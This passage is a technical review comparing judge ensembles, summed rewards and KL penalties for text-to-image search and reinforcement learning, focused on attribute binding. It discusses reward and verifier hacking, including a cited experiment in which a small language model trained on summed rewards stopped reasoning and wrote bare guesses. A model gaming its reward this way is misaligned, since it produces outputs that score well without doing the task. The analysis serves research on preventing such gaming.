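In every category, the ensemble did better than CLIPScore alone and worse than ImageReward alone. The 0.01 gap between the ensemble and ImageReward on colour could be chance, since each category has only 300 prompts, but ImageReward led in all six categories.

Averaging judges is usually justified when they all estimate the same quantity and make different errors, which partly cancel. That condition isn't met here because the aesthetic predictor estimates attractiveness. Averaging it with the others compromises between goals, which helps when the evaluation covers several qualities and hurts when it covers only one. *Tuning Real-World Image Restoration at Inference* (2026) used the same three judges to choose among repaired versions of degraded photographs. The full ensemble gave the best balance across quality measures, while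 single judges and pairs tended to favour one kind of measure.

### Is the aesthetic predictor to blame?

Ma and colleagues attribute the ensemble's loss on T2I-CompBench to the aesthetic predictor, which does not take the prompt as input. Used alone, the predictor lowered the colour score slightly and the texture score substantially.

But the aesthetic predictor probably isn't the whole explanation. The ensemble falls furthest behind ImageReward in shape, by 0.032, whereas picking by aesthetics did the most harm in texture and lowered the shape score by only 0.007. CLIPScore also trails ImageReward by the most in shape, so it probably held the ensemble back too. Running the ensemble without the aesthetic predictor would test this directly, but Ma and colleagues report no such run.

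Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *CARINOX*, built the nearest substitute, an ensemble in which every judge takes the prompt as input. They chose the four judges that most often ranked among the top three for agreement with human ratings: HPS, ImageReward, VQAScore and DA Score, which uses questions about each object with its attribute. Their method improves the starting noise by following the gradient of the four scores' sum. It limits the size of each judge's gradient before combining them, so that no judge dominates. The generator was SD-Turbo, which makes an image in one step.

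| Judge guiding the noise | Colour | Shape | Texture | Mean of all eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| HPS | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| ImageReward | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DA Score | **0.86** | **0.81** | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| All four | 0.85 | 0.73 | **0.80** | **0.55** |

The ensemble had the best mean, but DA Score alone matched it on colour and clearly beat it on shape. An ensemble can therefore do worse than its best member even when every judge uses the prompt, because the weaker judges' scores can override the best judge's choice. An ensemble is reasonable when it isn't known which judge suits the prompts, but for binding alone, a single well-chosen judge did at least as well in both studies.

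### Do ImageReward and the benchmark share errors?

ImageReward's lead on binding may also be partly an artefact of the benchmark, because ImageReward and BLIP-VQA, the benchmark's judge for colour, shape and texture, are both built on BLIP. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *ImageReward* that they kept some of BLIP's layers fixed while training on people's choices, because changing too much of the network led to overfitting. ImageReward may therefore share some of BLIP-VQA's errors. If both accept a certain kind of misbound image, picking with ImageReward would favour such images and BLIP-VQA would count them as correct. This is an inference from how the two models were made, as neither Ma and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues counted the misbound images that both accept.

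One comparison also suggests this. Kasaei and colleagues found that VQAScore agrees with human colour ratings better than ImageReward does. But in the noise-optimisation table, guidance from ImageReward produced a BLIP-VQA colour score of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for guidance from VQAScore. Shared errors would explain this reversal, but so would weak guidance from VQAScore, whose scores often cluster near the maximum and may then give the search little direction.

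Other results show that shared error cannot explain all of ImageReward's advantage over CLIPScore. ImageReward's agreement with human colour ratings is about twice CLIPScore's. *DPOK* (2023), a study of reinforcement learning for image generators, compared ImageReward with plain BLIP scores on pairs of images that people had labelled good or bad. On colour prompts, ImageReward picked the better image 86% of the time and BLIP 77%. Training on human choices evidently made ImageReward better at judging colour than BLIP's own score.

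Search guided by CLIPScore, which contains no BLIP component, provides a further check. It raised the colour score from 0.769 to 0.801, about half of ImageReward's gain, so at least that much doesn't depend on selecting images with a model related to the evaluator. But CLIP can barely detect swapped colours, so it probably achieved this gain mostly by choosing images in which every object and colour was present, which BLIP-VQA also rewards. The CLIP result therefore makes it less likely that the gain from search is an artefact of BLIP, but it doesn't show that search improved binding.

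Some researchers have selected images with the same model that scores them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, searched with BLIP-VQA on the T2I-CompBench binding prompts and openly called it an oracle. This is a fair way to compare the efficiency of search methods, which was their aim, but the scores are weak evidence about binding because an image that fools BLIP-VQA is both selected and scored as a success. BLIP-VQA is still the benchmark's default judge for colour. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used it to compare generators trained on different rewards and found only small differences on colour. A hidden preference for relatives of BLIP would matter most in such close comparisons. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), an audit of judges that count objects,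 argues that benchmark scores should always be reported with the name of the judge and how it was used, because the same image can pass with one judge and fail with another.

### The same ensemble with a different generator

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, repeated the comparison with Infinity-2B, an autoregressive generator with 2 billion parameters. It builds an image in 13 stages, from a coarse version of the whole picture to a fine one, with each stage depending on the ones before. They used the same rank-averaged ensemble and added a fifth picker, LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that had been further trained to check images against prompts. Each picker chose from 195 images.

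| Category | No search | Aesthetic predictor | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Ensemble | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | **0.84** | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | **0.62** | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | **0.74** | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Spatial | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | **0.36** |
| Counting | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | **0.62** |
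| Complex | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | **0.41** | 0.40 | **0.41** |

ImageReward again beat the ensemble on colour, shape and texture, this time by 0.03 to 0.04. The ensemble was slightly ahead on spatial prompts and level on counting. The order was the same on all three binding categories for two quite different generators, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

LLaVA-OneVision's clearest advantage was on spatial prompts such as "a giraffe on the right of a wallet", where it scored 0.36 against ImageReward's 0.27. It is much slower, taking about 500 milliseconds per image, compared with 25 for ImageReward and 800 for generating the image. On the binding categories it came within 0.02 of ImageReward, although it is not a version of BLIP. If the two pickers are equally good at binding, shared BLIP errors account for at most a small part of ImageReward's score.

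In a second comparison, LLaVA-OneVision passed or failed each image and ImageReward broke the ties. When choosing among 195 independent images, this pair scored 0.84 on colour, 0.61 on shape, 0.75 on texture and 0.35 on spatial prompts. Unlike the rank-averaged ensemble, it roughly matched ImageReward on binding and kept nearly all of LLaVA-OneVision's spatial advantage. Because the two judges have separate roles, a weak judge cannot outvote a strong one, but an image that both wrongly accept can still be selected.

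Riise and colleagues also tested beam search on GenEval. This method keeps several partly built images, tries several continuations of each at every stage, scores the finished results and carries the best forward. It raised the overall pass rate from 67% to 83% and the pass rate on the binding task from 55% to 74%. GenEval doesn't use BLIP-VQA, so these gains cannot come from errors shared with it.

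Much of the binding gain may nevertheless come from fewer images with missing objects. The pass rate for prompts that only ask for two objects rose from 78% to 97%. If both objects appeared at the same rates on the binding prompts, search raised the share of images with the right colours, among those containing both objects, from about 71% (0.55/0.78) to 76% (0.74/0.97). By this rough estimate, binding improved by only about 6 points, compared with 19 in the headline rate, and about a quarter of the images with both objects still have wrong colours. The comparison did not include the ensemble, so it cannot show whether averaging would have done better or worse.

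### Overfitting to the picker

The score used to choose an image keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but other measures can fall. Riise and colleagues generated 500 images for each DrawBench prompt and found that the expected best score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. Choosing the image with the highest aesthetic score out of 390 raised that score from 6.06 to 7.19 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67. For the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the aesthetic predictor chose an image without a ring.

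Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. They also observed it in a simpler setting, where they used an image classifier to choose among pictures of a named class. As the search continued, individual pictures looked more typical of the class, but the set became less varied.

Averaging limits this kind of overfitting. In the study by Riise and colleagues, a search using the ensemble with 390 candidates raised all three judges' scores at once. But the search was designed to raise those scores, so the result cannot reveal errors that all three judges share.

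Judges can also be used one after another instead of being averaged. Zhang and colleagues used one classifier to adjust each image, a second to choose among the adjusted images, and a third to measure how often the result belonged to the requested class. With eight candidates, accuracy was 49%, compared with 36% when one classifier was used for both adjusting and choosing. The first two classifiers differed mainly in input resolution, so even a closely related second judge caught some of the first one's errors. However, producing an image of the right class is a much simpler task than binding.

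### Staying near one starting noise

Another way to limit overfitting is to restrict how far the search may go. Ma and colleagues tested a method they call zero-order search, which starts from one random noise *n* and considers only candidates at a fixed distance λ from it:

$$S_n^{\lambda} = \{\,y : d(y, n) = \lambda\,\}$$

The method generates an image from each of a few such candidates, scores the images and repeats the process from the noise that gave the best image. This is a loose proximity constraint, because it limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the start. A second method, search over paths, adds some noise back to partly finished images and explores several ways of finishing them.

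The table shows the language-model grader's scores on DrawBench at the same budget. Without search, the score was 84.29.

| Picker | Random search | Zero-order search | Search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIPScore | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| Ensemble | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Both local methods scored lower than random search with every picker. With ImageReward, zero-order search lost almost a third of the gain. If random search had been exploiting the pickers' errors badly enough to harm the images, staying near the start should have improved the grader's scores. The improvements were tiny on these prompts. When CLIPScore was the picker, for example, the aesthetic score fell to 5.72 under zero-order search and 5.68 under random search.

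Local search helped more in the experiment with image classes, where it preserved more of the variety that random search lost. A small step size λ made the search slightly less efficient, and a large one brought back the loss of variety. Ma and colleagues did not report local search on T2I-CompBench, so its effect on binding in FLUX.1-dev is unknown.

The noise optimisation by Kasaei and colleagues uses a different constraint. It adds a small multiple of the following term to the reward, where *d* is the number of values in the noise ε:

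$$K(\epsilon) = (d-1)\log\lVert\epsilon\rVert - \frac{\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2}{2}$$

This term is largest when the noise has length √(*d*−1), close to the typical length of random noise. It stops the search from giving the generator abnormal noise, which can degrade the image. Because it depends only on length, it does not keep the search near its starting point. It also cannot exclude ordinary noise that produces a misbound image.

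Their results also suggest that relying on one starting point gives worse results. Optimising from five random starts and keeping the best result raised the BLIP-VQA colour score on SD-Turbo only from 0.85 to 0.86, but human ratings of the colour images rose from 0.69 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human test had only 200 prompts across eight categories. Five starts also take about five times as much computation as one, so part of the improvement may come from the larger search.

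## Summing several rewards in reinforcement learning

A judge ensemble's mistake gives the user one bad image in a search, but the same mistake in training teaches the generator to produce more such images. Many systems that train on several rewards add or average them. *UniGen-1.5* (2025), for example, averages four. Sums and averages are equivalent in GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any constant factor.

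### Training on one reward or two

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a model that handles text and images and generates pictures as sequences of tokens. One run used HPS, a preference reward built on CLIP. Another used the object detector Grounding DINO, and a third used ORM, a multimodal language model tuned to answer "Yes" only if an image matches the whole prompt. The last run combined HPS with the detector. Training took about 3,000 steps on prompts from *T2I-R1* (2025), an earlier system that averages several rewards.

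In *T2I-R1*, the detector reward is the share of the prompt's objects that the detector finds, with adjustments for prompts that specify positions or numbers. It ignores colour, so an image with swapped colours still gets the full reward. HPS scores agree only weakly with human judgements on colour prompts, so neither reward in the sum reliably penalises misbinding.

Training on a single reward mostly improved the metrics closest to it. Training on the detector or ORM steadily raised that reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA (a measure of image quality). Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores, and all the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. HPS training produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, while detector and ORM training produced simple scenes with the objects in the centre.

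Summing HPS and the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains in both rewards. But HPS still pushed the images towards oversaturation, and PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise in any of the four runs. The VQAScore result matters most here because VQAScore matched human judgements on colour prompts better than the other judges compared at the start.

### Damaged objects that every reward accepts

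All four runs also produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, and people had labelled one image as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A reward received 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring it lower.

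| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

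HPS and the detector have similar accuracies for different reasons. HPS always picks an image, but does little better than chance. The detector usually can't distinguish the images, but when it can, it is right 78% of the time.

These ties help explain why the sum failed. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, so HPS alone determined which image had the higher sum. In one pair, for the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", the detector gave both images 0.4 and ORM gave both 1.0, but HPS gave the clean image 0.329 and the damaged one 0.336. Any weighted sum of these rewards is therefore higher for the damaged image, by 0.007 times the weight on HPS. In a GRPO group of these two images, the damaged image would have an advantage of +1 and the clean one −1.

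Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward to supply the missing ability. The reward is computed by prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and using the probability of "no" as the score. They left the model unchanged and optimised only the question. A program repeatedly collected the images the model got wrong, used a language model to criticise and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. This needed only about 200 labelled images. They describe no separate test set, so the accuracy of 0.80 may somewhat overstate its accuracy on new images.

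Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward helped more than adding the detector to HPS. On EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a multimodal language model rates how faithful images are to reality, the smaller Janus-Pro scored 0.783 when trained on the detector and 0.784 when trained on HPS and the detector together. With ArtifactReward added, these scores rose to 0.895 and 0.876. Hong and colleagues did not run the equivalent experiment for misbinding, which would add a judge specialising in attribute swaps.

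### Scores for consistency and for colour

Hong and colleagues tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark by Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025). Its 1,000 prompts require general knowledge and mostly avoid naming what the image should show. For example, "Einstein's favorite musical instrument" calls for a violin. GPT-4o rates each image for realism, aesthetic quality and consistency, which is how fully the image shows what the prompt calls for. The table gives the consistency scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

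| Training reward | Janus-Pro-1B | with ArtifactReward | Janus-Pro-7B | with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | – | 0.434 | – |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.416 | 0.426 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.315 | 0.445 | 0.447 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.442 | 0.467 |
| HPS + detector | 0.319 | 0.334 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.466 | 0.495 |

On the 1B model, ORM alone did as well as the sum of HPS and the detector. T2I-R1, which Hong and colleagues describe as an ensemble of four rewards, did slightly better than both. On the 7B model, the sum of two rewards beat T2I-R1, and HPS alone did worse than no training. ArtifactReward improved realism in every run, but its effect on consistency ranged from zero to about 0.03.

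None of this measures binding. A model can score badly on WISE because it doesn't know which instrument Einstein played, and a good score is only weak evidence that the model would put red on the cube and blue on the sphere.

*T2I-R1* comes closer, because it reports T2I-CompBench scores for Janus-Pro-7B trained on different combinations of rewards. Like BLIP-VQA, the VQA reward in the table is based on questions about each object with its attribute.

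| Training reward | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.353 | 0.494 | 0.206 |
| HPS | 0.813 | 0.605 | 0.731 | 0.238 |
| Detector | 0.742 | 0.514 | 0.649 | 0.304 |
| VQA | 0.817 | 0.602 | 0.731 | 0.297 |
| ORM | 0.782 | 0.564 | 0.701 | 0.330 |
| HPS + detector | **0.821** | **0.607** | **0.744** | 0.319 |
| HPS + detector + VQA | 0.813 | 0.585 | 0.724 | **0.338** |
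| All four | 0.760 | 0.574 | 0.690 | 0.280 |

The detector raised the colour score by 0.106, even though it does not check colours. *T2I-R1* attributes the whole increase to more of the requested objects appearing. The increase is more than half of the best combination's gain of 0.185, so a large part of that gain may have little to do with binding.

Adding the detector to HPS helped mainly with spatial prompts, where HPS is weak, and raised the colour score by only 0.008. Averaging all four rewards gave a lower colour score than HPS, VQA or ORM alone. The final T2I-R1 model therefore uses three rewards and leaves out ORM, although Hong and colleagues describe it differently.

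Visual quality is the stronger reason to combine rewards. Training on the VQA reward alone gave almost the same colour score as training on the three-reward average, but people rated the visual quality of the resulting images at 0.218, compared with 2.063 for the average. The VQA-only colour score is also somewhat suspect, because it comes from BLIP-VQA, a judge very similar to the reward.

### How one reward pays for another

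With a sum, an image can make up for a failure on one reward by doing well on another. If *a* is a score for attractiveness, *b* a score for binding, and the weights are *w*, a misbound image beats a correct one whenever

$$w_a\,(a_{\text{misbound}} - a_{\text{correct}}) > w_b\,(b_{\text{correct}} - b_{\text{misbound}})$$

This can happen even if the binding judge makes no mistakes. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem for language models, and its argument carries over to images. Suppose a generator can learn one of two styles. Striking pictures always satisfy a preference reward but bind correctly only 10% of the time. Careful pictures bind correctly 91% of the time but satisfy the preference reward only 10% of the time. The expected sum of the two rewards is 1.10 for the striking style and 1.01 for the careful one, so training favours the striking style.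 When Li and colleagues simulated GRPO with these probabilities, the model ended up choosing only the striking option, even though it began with a 45% chance of choosing the careful option and a 5% chance of choosing the striking one.

GRPO can cancel the effect of giving binding a larger weight. On a hard prompt, every image in a group may be misbound, so the rewards differ only in attractiveness. Normalisation then scales these differences to unit variance, however small the weight on attractiveness.

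Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for a short response. Trained on correctness alone, the model solved 48% of the test problems within four attempts. Trained on the sum of the two rewards, it solved 14%, the same as before training, because it stopped reasoning and wrote a bare guess of about nine tokens. Weighting correctness nine times as heavily as brevity raised this to only 20%.

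Taking the minimum of the two rewards should prevent such trades, because a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. When rewards are either 0 or 1, an output must pass both tests to earn anything. This rule also gave 14%. A long correct solution earned nothing, while a short guess was occasionally right and earned the full reward, so the model again learned to guess. In image training, this rule would give a plain but correctly bound picture zero, the same as a misbound one. If few images pass both tests, the generator gets little guidance about binding.

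Taking the minimum of image rewards has two further weaknesses. First, the rewards have different scales, so the minimum of HPS and the detector score is often just HPS. In the example of the shoes and the chair, the minimum would again favour the damaged image. Second, no rule for combining scores can reject an image that every judge passes, as the arithmetic of shared errors showed.

Some systems use a partial must-pass rule. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) gives an image zero reward if its CLIP similarity to the prompt is below a threshold. Otherwise, it multiplies the similarity by a factor that grows exponentially with the aesthetic score. The threshold blocks images that have little to do with the prompt. But swapping two colours barely changes CLIP similarity, so a misbound image will usually pass, and each extra point on the aesthetic scale then multiplies its reward by 2.7.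 Other systems use vetoes, or gates that count one reward only when another is satisfied.

### Normalising each reward separately

A sum also hides how much influence each reward has. Let *z* be an image's score on reward *m* after subtracting the group's mean for that reward and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The GRPO advantage of image *i* under a weighted sum is then

$$\hat A_i = \sum_m \frac{w_m\,\sigma_m}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}\, z_{m,i}$$

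where the total refers to the spread of the summed reward. A reward's influence therefore depends on its spread within the group as well as on its weight. A reward whose scores all lie close together has almost no say unless the others are tied.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-GRPO*, normalise each reward separately and then average the results:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, z_{m,i}$$

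Normalising each reward separately removes the effect of scale. *APE* (2026) points out that it can also distinguish images that a sum treats as equal. Suppose that, of ten images, five are attractive and two are correctly bound, including one that is both. A sum gives an attractive but misbound image and a plain but correct one the same score of 1. After separate normalisation, attractiveness is worth +1 or −1, while correct binding, being rarer, is worth +2 and misbinding −0.5. The attractive misbound images then total 0.5 and the plain correct one totals 1. The preference would reverse if correct binding were common and attractive images rare.

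Lyu and colleagues tested the method on prompts requesting specific text in one of ten colours, such as a cake topper with "30 Years Young" in orange. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 17,641 prompts and tested it on 914. One reward measured spelling, and PickScore measured general quality. For colour, a vision-language model answered questions such as "purple text?", and the reward was the probability it assigned to "Yes".

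| Method | Colour | Spelling | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Plain sum | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO without the factor 1/*M* | **0.984** | **0.955** | **23.78** |

PickScore, which the plain sum had largely neglected, benefited most. Raising its weight in the sum to 4, 7 or 10 also increased the score, but worsened colour and spelling. Multi-GRPO also branches the generation process at early steps to judge them better. Branching alone raised PickScore only modestly, so separate normalisation probably accounts for most of the difference.

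For colour, separate normalisation added only 0.005. Removing the constant factor 1/*M* added 0.032 more, although this changes only the size of the training updates. Differences between ways of combining rewards can therefore partly reflect how strongly each one trains the model. All three scores in the table are also the training rewards, so they don't measure whether people would agree that the colours are right. Each prompt fixes the colour of only one item, which is easier than keeping two objects' colours apart.

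With separate normalisation, a gain in one reward can still offset a loss in another. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment, separate normalisation gave 15%, barely better than the plain sum. Results in other language tasks are mixed. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that it gave higher test accuracy than the plain sum with three rewards but not with four.

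### A reward from the generator's own errors

All the rewards so far come from separate judges, many of which share components. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, use the generator itself. Their method, SOLACE, takes a finished image in the generator's compressed internal format, adds known random noise, and measures how accurately the generator can identify that noise when given the same prompt. With *K* samples of noise ε and the generator's estimates ε̂, the reward at one noise level is

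$$S = -\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat\epsilon_k - \epsilon_k\rVert^2 + \delta\Bigr)$$

where δ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The final reward averages *S* over several noise levels. The idea is that a generator trained on a huge number of captioned pictures should find it easier to remove noise from a realistic image that fits its prompt.

Kim and Cho applied SOLACE to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, both on its own and after training on another reward. The training prompts came from a text-rendering task rather than GenEval.

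| Training | GenEval, all six tasks | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 22.34 |
| SOLACE | 0.71 | 22.41 |
| PickScore | 0.54 | **23.50** |
| PickScore, then SOLACE | 0.77 | 22.73 |
| GenEval | **0.95** | 22.51 |
| GenEval, then SOLACE | 0.92 | 22.50 |

Training on PickScore alone lowered the GenEval score by 0.11. In one example, the tuned model drew a yellow motorcycle for the prompt "a yellow bicycle and a red motorcycle". Further training with SOLACE more than reversed the loss and kept about a third of the gain in PickScore. Neither reward uses GenEval's detector, so the recovery cannot come from exploiting that detector. Kim and Cho report only the total over GenEval's six tasks, so it is still unclear how much of the recovery concerns binding.

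The benefit varied between generators. Kim and Cho found that GenEval scores rose from 0.51 to 0.58 on the larger version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 0.23 to 0.25 on the older SDXL, but stayed at 0.66 on FLUX.1-dev. They used SOLACE after the other rewards instead of adding it to them, so these results do not show how SOLACE would work as part of a sum.

SOLACE should make different errors from CLIP-based judges, but it has its own weaknesses. A generator that strongly associates bananas with yellow might remove noise easily from a yellow banana even when the prompt asks for a white one. Kim and Cho acknowledge that using the prompt reduces this risk but does not remove it. On prompts with rare combinations, they found CLIPScore almost unchanged, at 0.275, but CLIPScore is poor at detecting swapped attributes.

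SOLACE is also vulnerable to reward hacking. When Kim and Cho trained on too many denoising steps, the generator began to produce blank or textureless images, in which added noise is very easy to identify. A KL penalty alone did not prevent this, so they restricted training to the last 60% of the steps.

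## Penalties for moving away from the base model

A KL penalty, which lowers a generator's reward the further it departs from its base model, is the usual protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, although it did not stop Kim and Cho's generator from drawing blank images. Base models also misbind often, so a generator can stay very close to its base model and still put the colours on the wrong objects.

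### The objective and its optimum

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's distribution π has moved from a reference distribution, usually that of the base model. For a given prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when both models produce every image equally often. It is large when the tuned model often produces images that are very rare under the reference. Training then maximises the expected reward minus the penalty:

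$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for *R* and substituting into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$$

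Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals *p*\*, so *p*\* is the optimum. *p*\* is the base model's distribution with each image's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

In a comparison of two images, *Z* cancels. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use this to give the odds of one image *a* against another image *b*:

$$\text{odds at the optimum} = \text{odds under the reference} \times e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

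### A base model that misbinds 70% of the time

Suppose a prompt asks for a red cube and a blue sphere, and the base model swaps the colours in 70% of the images that contain both shapes and both colours. The odds that such an image is misbound are then 7 to 3. The table shows the share of such images that are misbound at the optimum for three judges.

| Judge | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
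| Scores both kinds equally | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Scores misbound images 0.1 higher | 72% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Scores correct images 0.1 higher | 68% | 46% | under 0.1% |

With the blind judge, the exponential factor is 1, so the base odds remain at any value of β. With the judge that scores misbound images higher, the odds at β = 0.1 are 7/3 × e, or about 6.3 to 1, which means 86% of images are misbound. A strong penalty of β = 1 limits this share to 72%, but it also limits the improvement from the judge that scores correct images higher. That judge would raise the share of correct images from 30% to 54% at β = 0.1, but only to 32% at β = 1.

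The penalty therefore reduces the harm from a wrong judge and the benefit from a correct one by the same factor. It contains no information about which colour belongs on which object, so that information has to come from the reward.

Here the penalty is larger for correct binding than for misbinding, because the base model already misbinds 70% of the time. A model that always binds correctly, but otherwise draws as the base model does, has a divergence of −log 0.3, or 1.20. This is more than three times the divergence of a model that always misbinds, which is −log 0.7, or 0.36.

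KL penalties work better against errors that the base model rarely makes. Suppose it produces one garbled picture for every million ordinary ones, and the judge overrates the garbled picture by a full point. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of such a picture by about 22,000, but garbled pictures still make up only about 2% of images. Misbound images are much more common to begin with, so if the judge overrated them by the same amount, they would make up almost all of the output. KL penalties should therefore be much better at preventing strange-looking images than at preventing swapped colours.

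### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues' experiments fit this prediction on image quality. At each step, their generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image. The penalty is easy to compute because the training version adds normally distributed noise at every step, which makes the KL divergence of a step proportional to the squared difference between the tuned and base models' velocities.

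They trained on GenEval once without a penalty and once with β = 0.04, and measured image quality on DrawBench.

| Training | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |

Both runs reached the same GenEval score. The penalised run needed longer training to reach it, but only that run kept its image quality. Liu and colleagues stress that the penalty still allowed the full gain in reward, so it is not just a form of early stopping.

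GenEval gives a sharp picture and a degraded one the same reward if both show the right objects. The formula for the optimum keeps images with equal rewards in the proportions they had under the base model. Quality survived because the base model rarely produces degraded pictures. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective preserves the base model's proportions.

The ratio of misbound images that GenEval wrongly passes to correct images also stays the same. Suppose half of a base model's images pass, and 4% of all its images are misbound but pass anyway. If training makes every image pass and preserves the proportions, that 4% doubles to 8%. The penalty prevents it from rising further.

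A penalty coefficient β of 0.04 hardly restrains a reward that separates images by a full point, since it allows their relative odds to change by a factor of e²⁵. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the judge's scores, when the judge gives the images nearly equal scores. If the standard deviation is about 0.01, for example, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.0004.

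Liu and colleagues also trained on PickScore. The penalty made little difference to measured quality in this case, perhaps because PickScore overlaps with the quality measures. Without the penalty, however, the generator produced nearly identical images in a single style from different starting noise.

Liu and colleagues give GenEval's category scores only for the penalised model, so the effect of the penalty on binding is unknown. That model learned something about binding that carried over to new objects. When it was trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, the pass rate for binding rose from 47% to 77%, and the rate for drawing two objects rose from 73% to 94%. If both objects appeared as often on the binding prompts as on the two-object prompts, the share of images with both objects that also had the right colours rose from about 64% to 82%. On T2I-CompBench++, where the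 judge is BLIP-VQA, training on GenEval-style prompts raised the colour score from 0.80 to 0.84 and the shape score from 0.57 to 0.61, while the texture score fell from 0.73 to 0.72. These gains came from a reward that checks each object's colour separately.

### GARDO and the cost of a constant penalty

He and colleagues object that a constant penalty slows learning, because it keeps the generator close to a base model that is worse than what training could achieve. Their alternative, GARDO, penalises only suspicious images and updates the reference model during training. They tested it on the same generator. Each run in the table had 2,000 training steps with GenEval as the reward. HPSv3 is a preference reward from the same series as HPSv2. Diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt.

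| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
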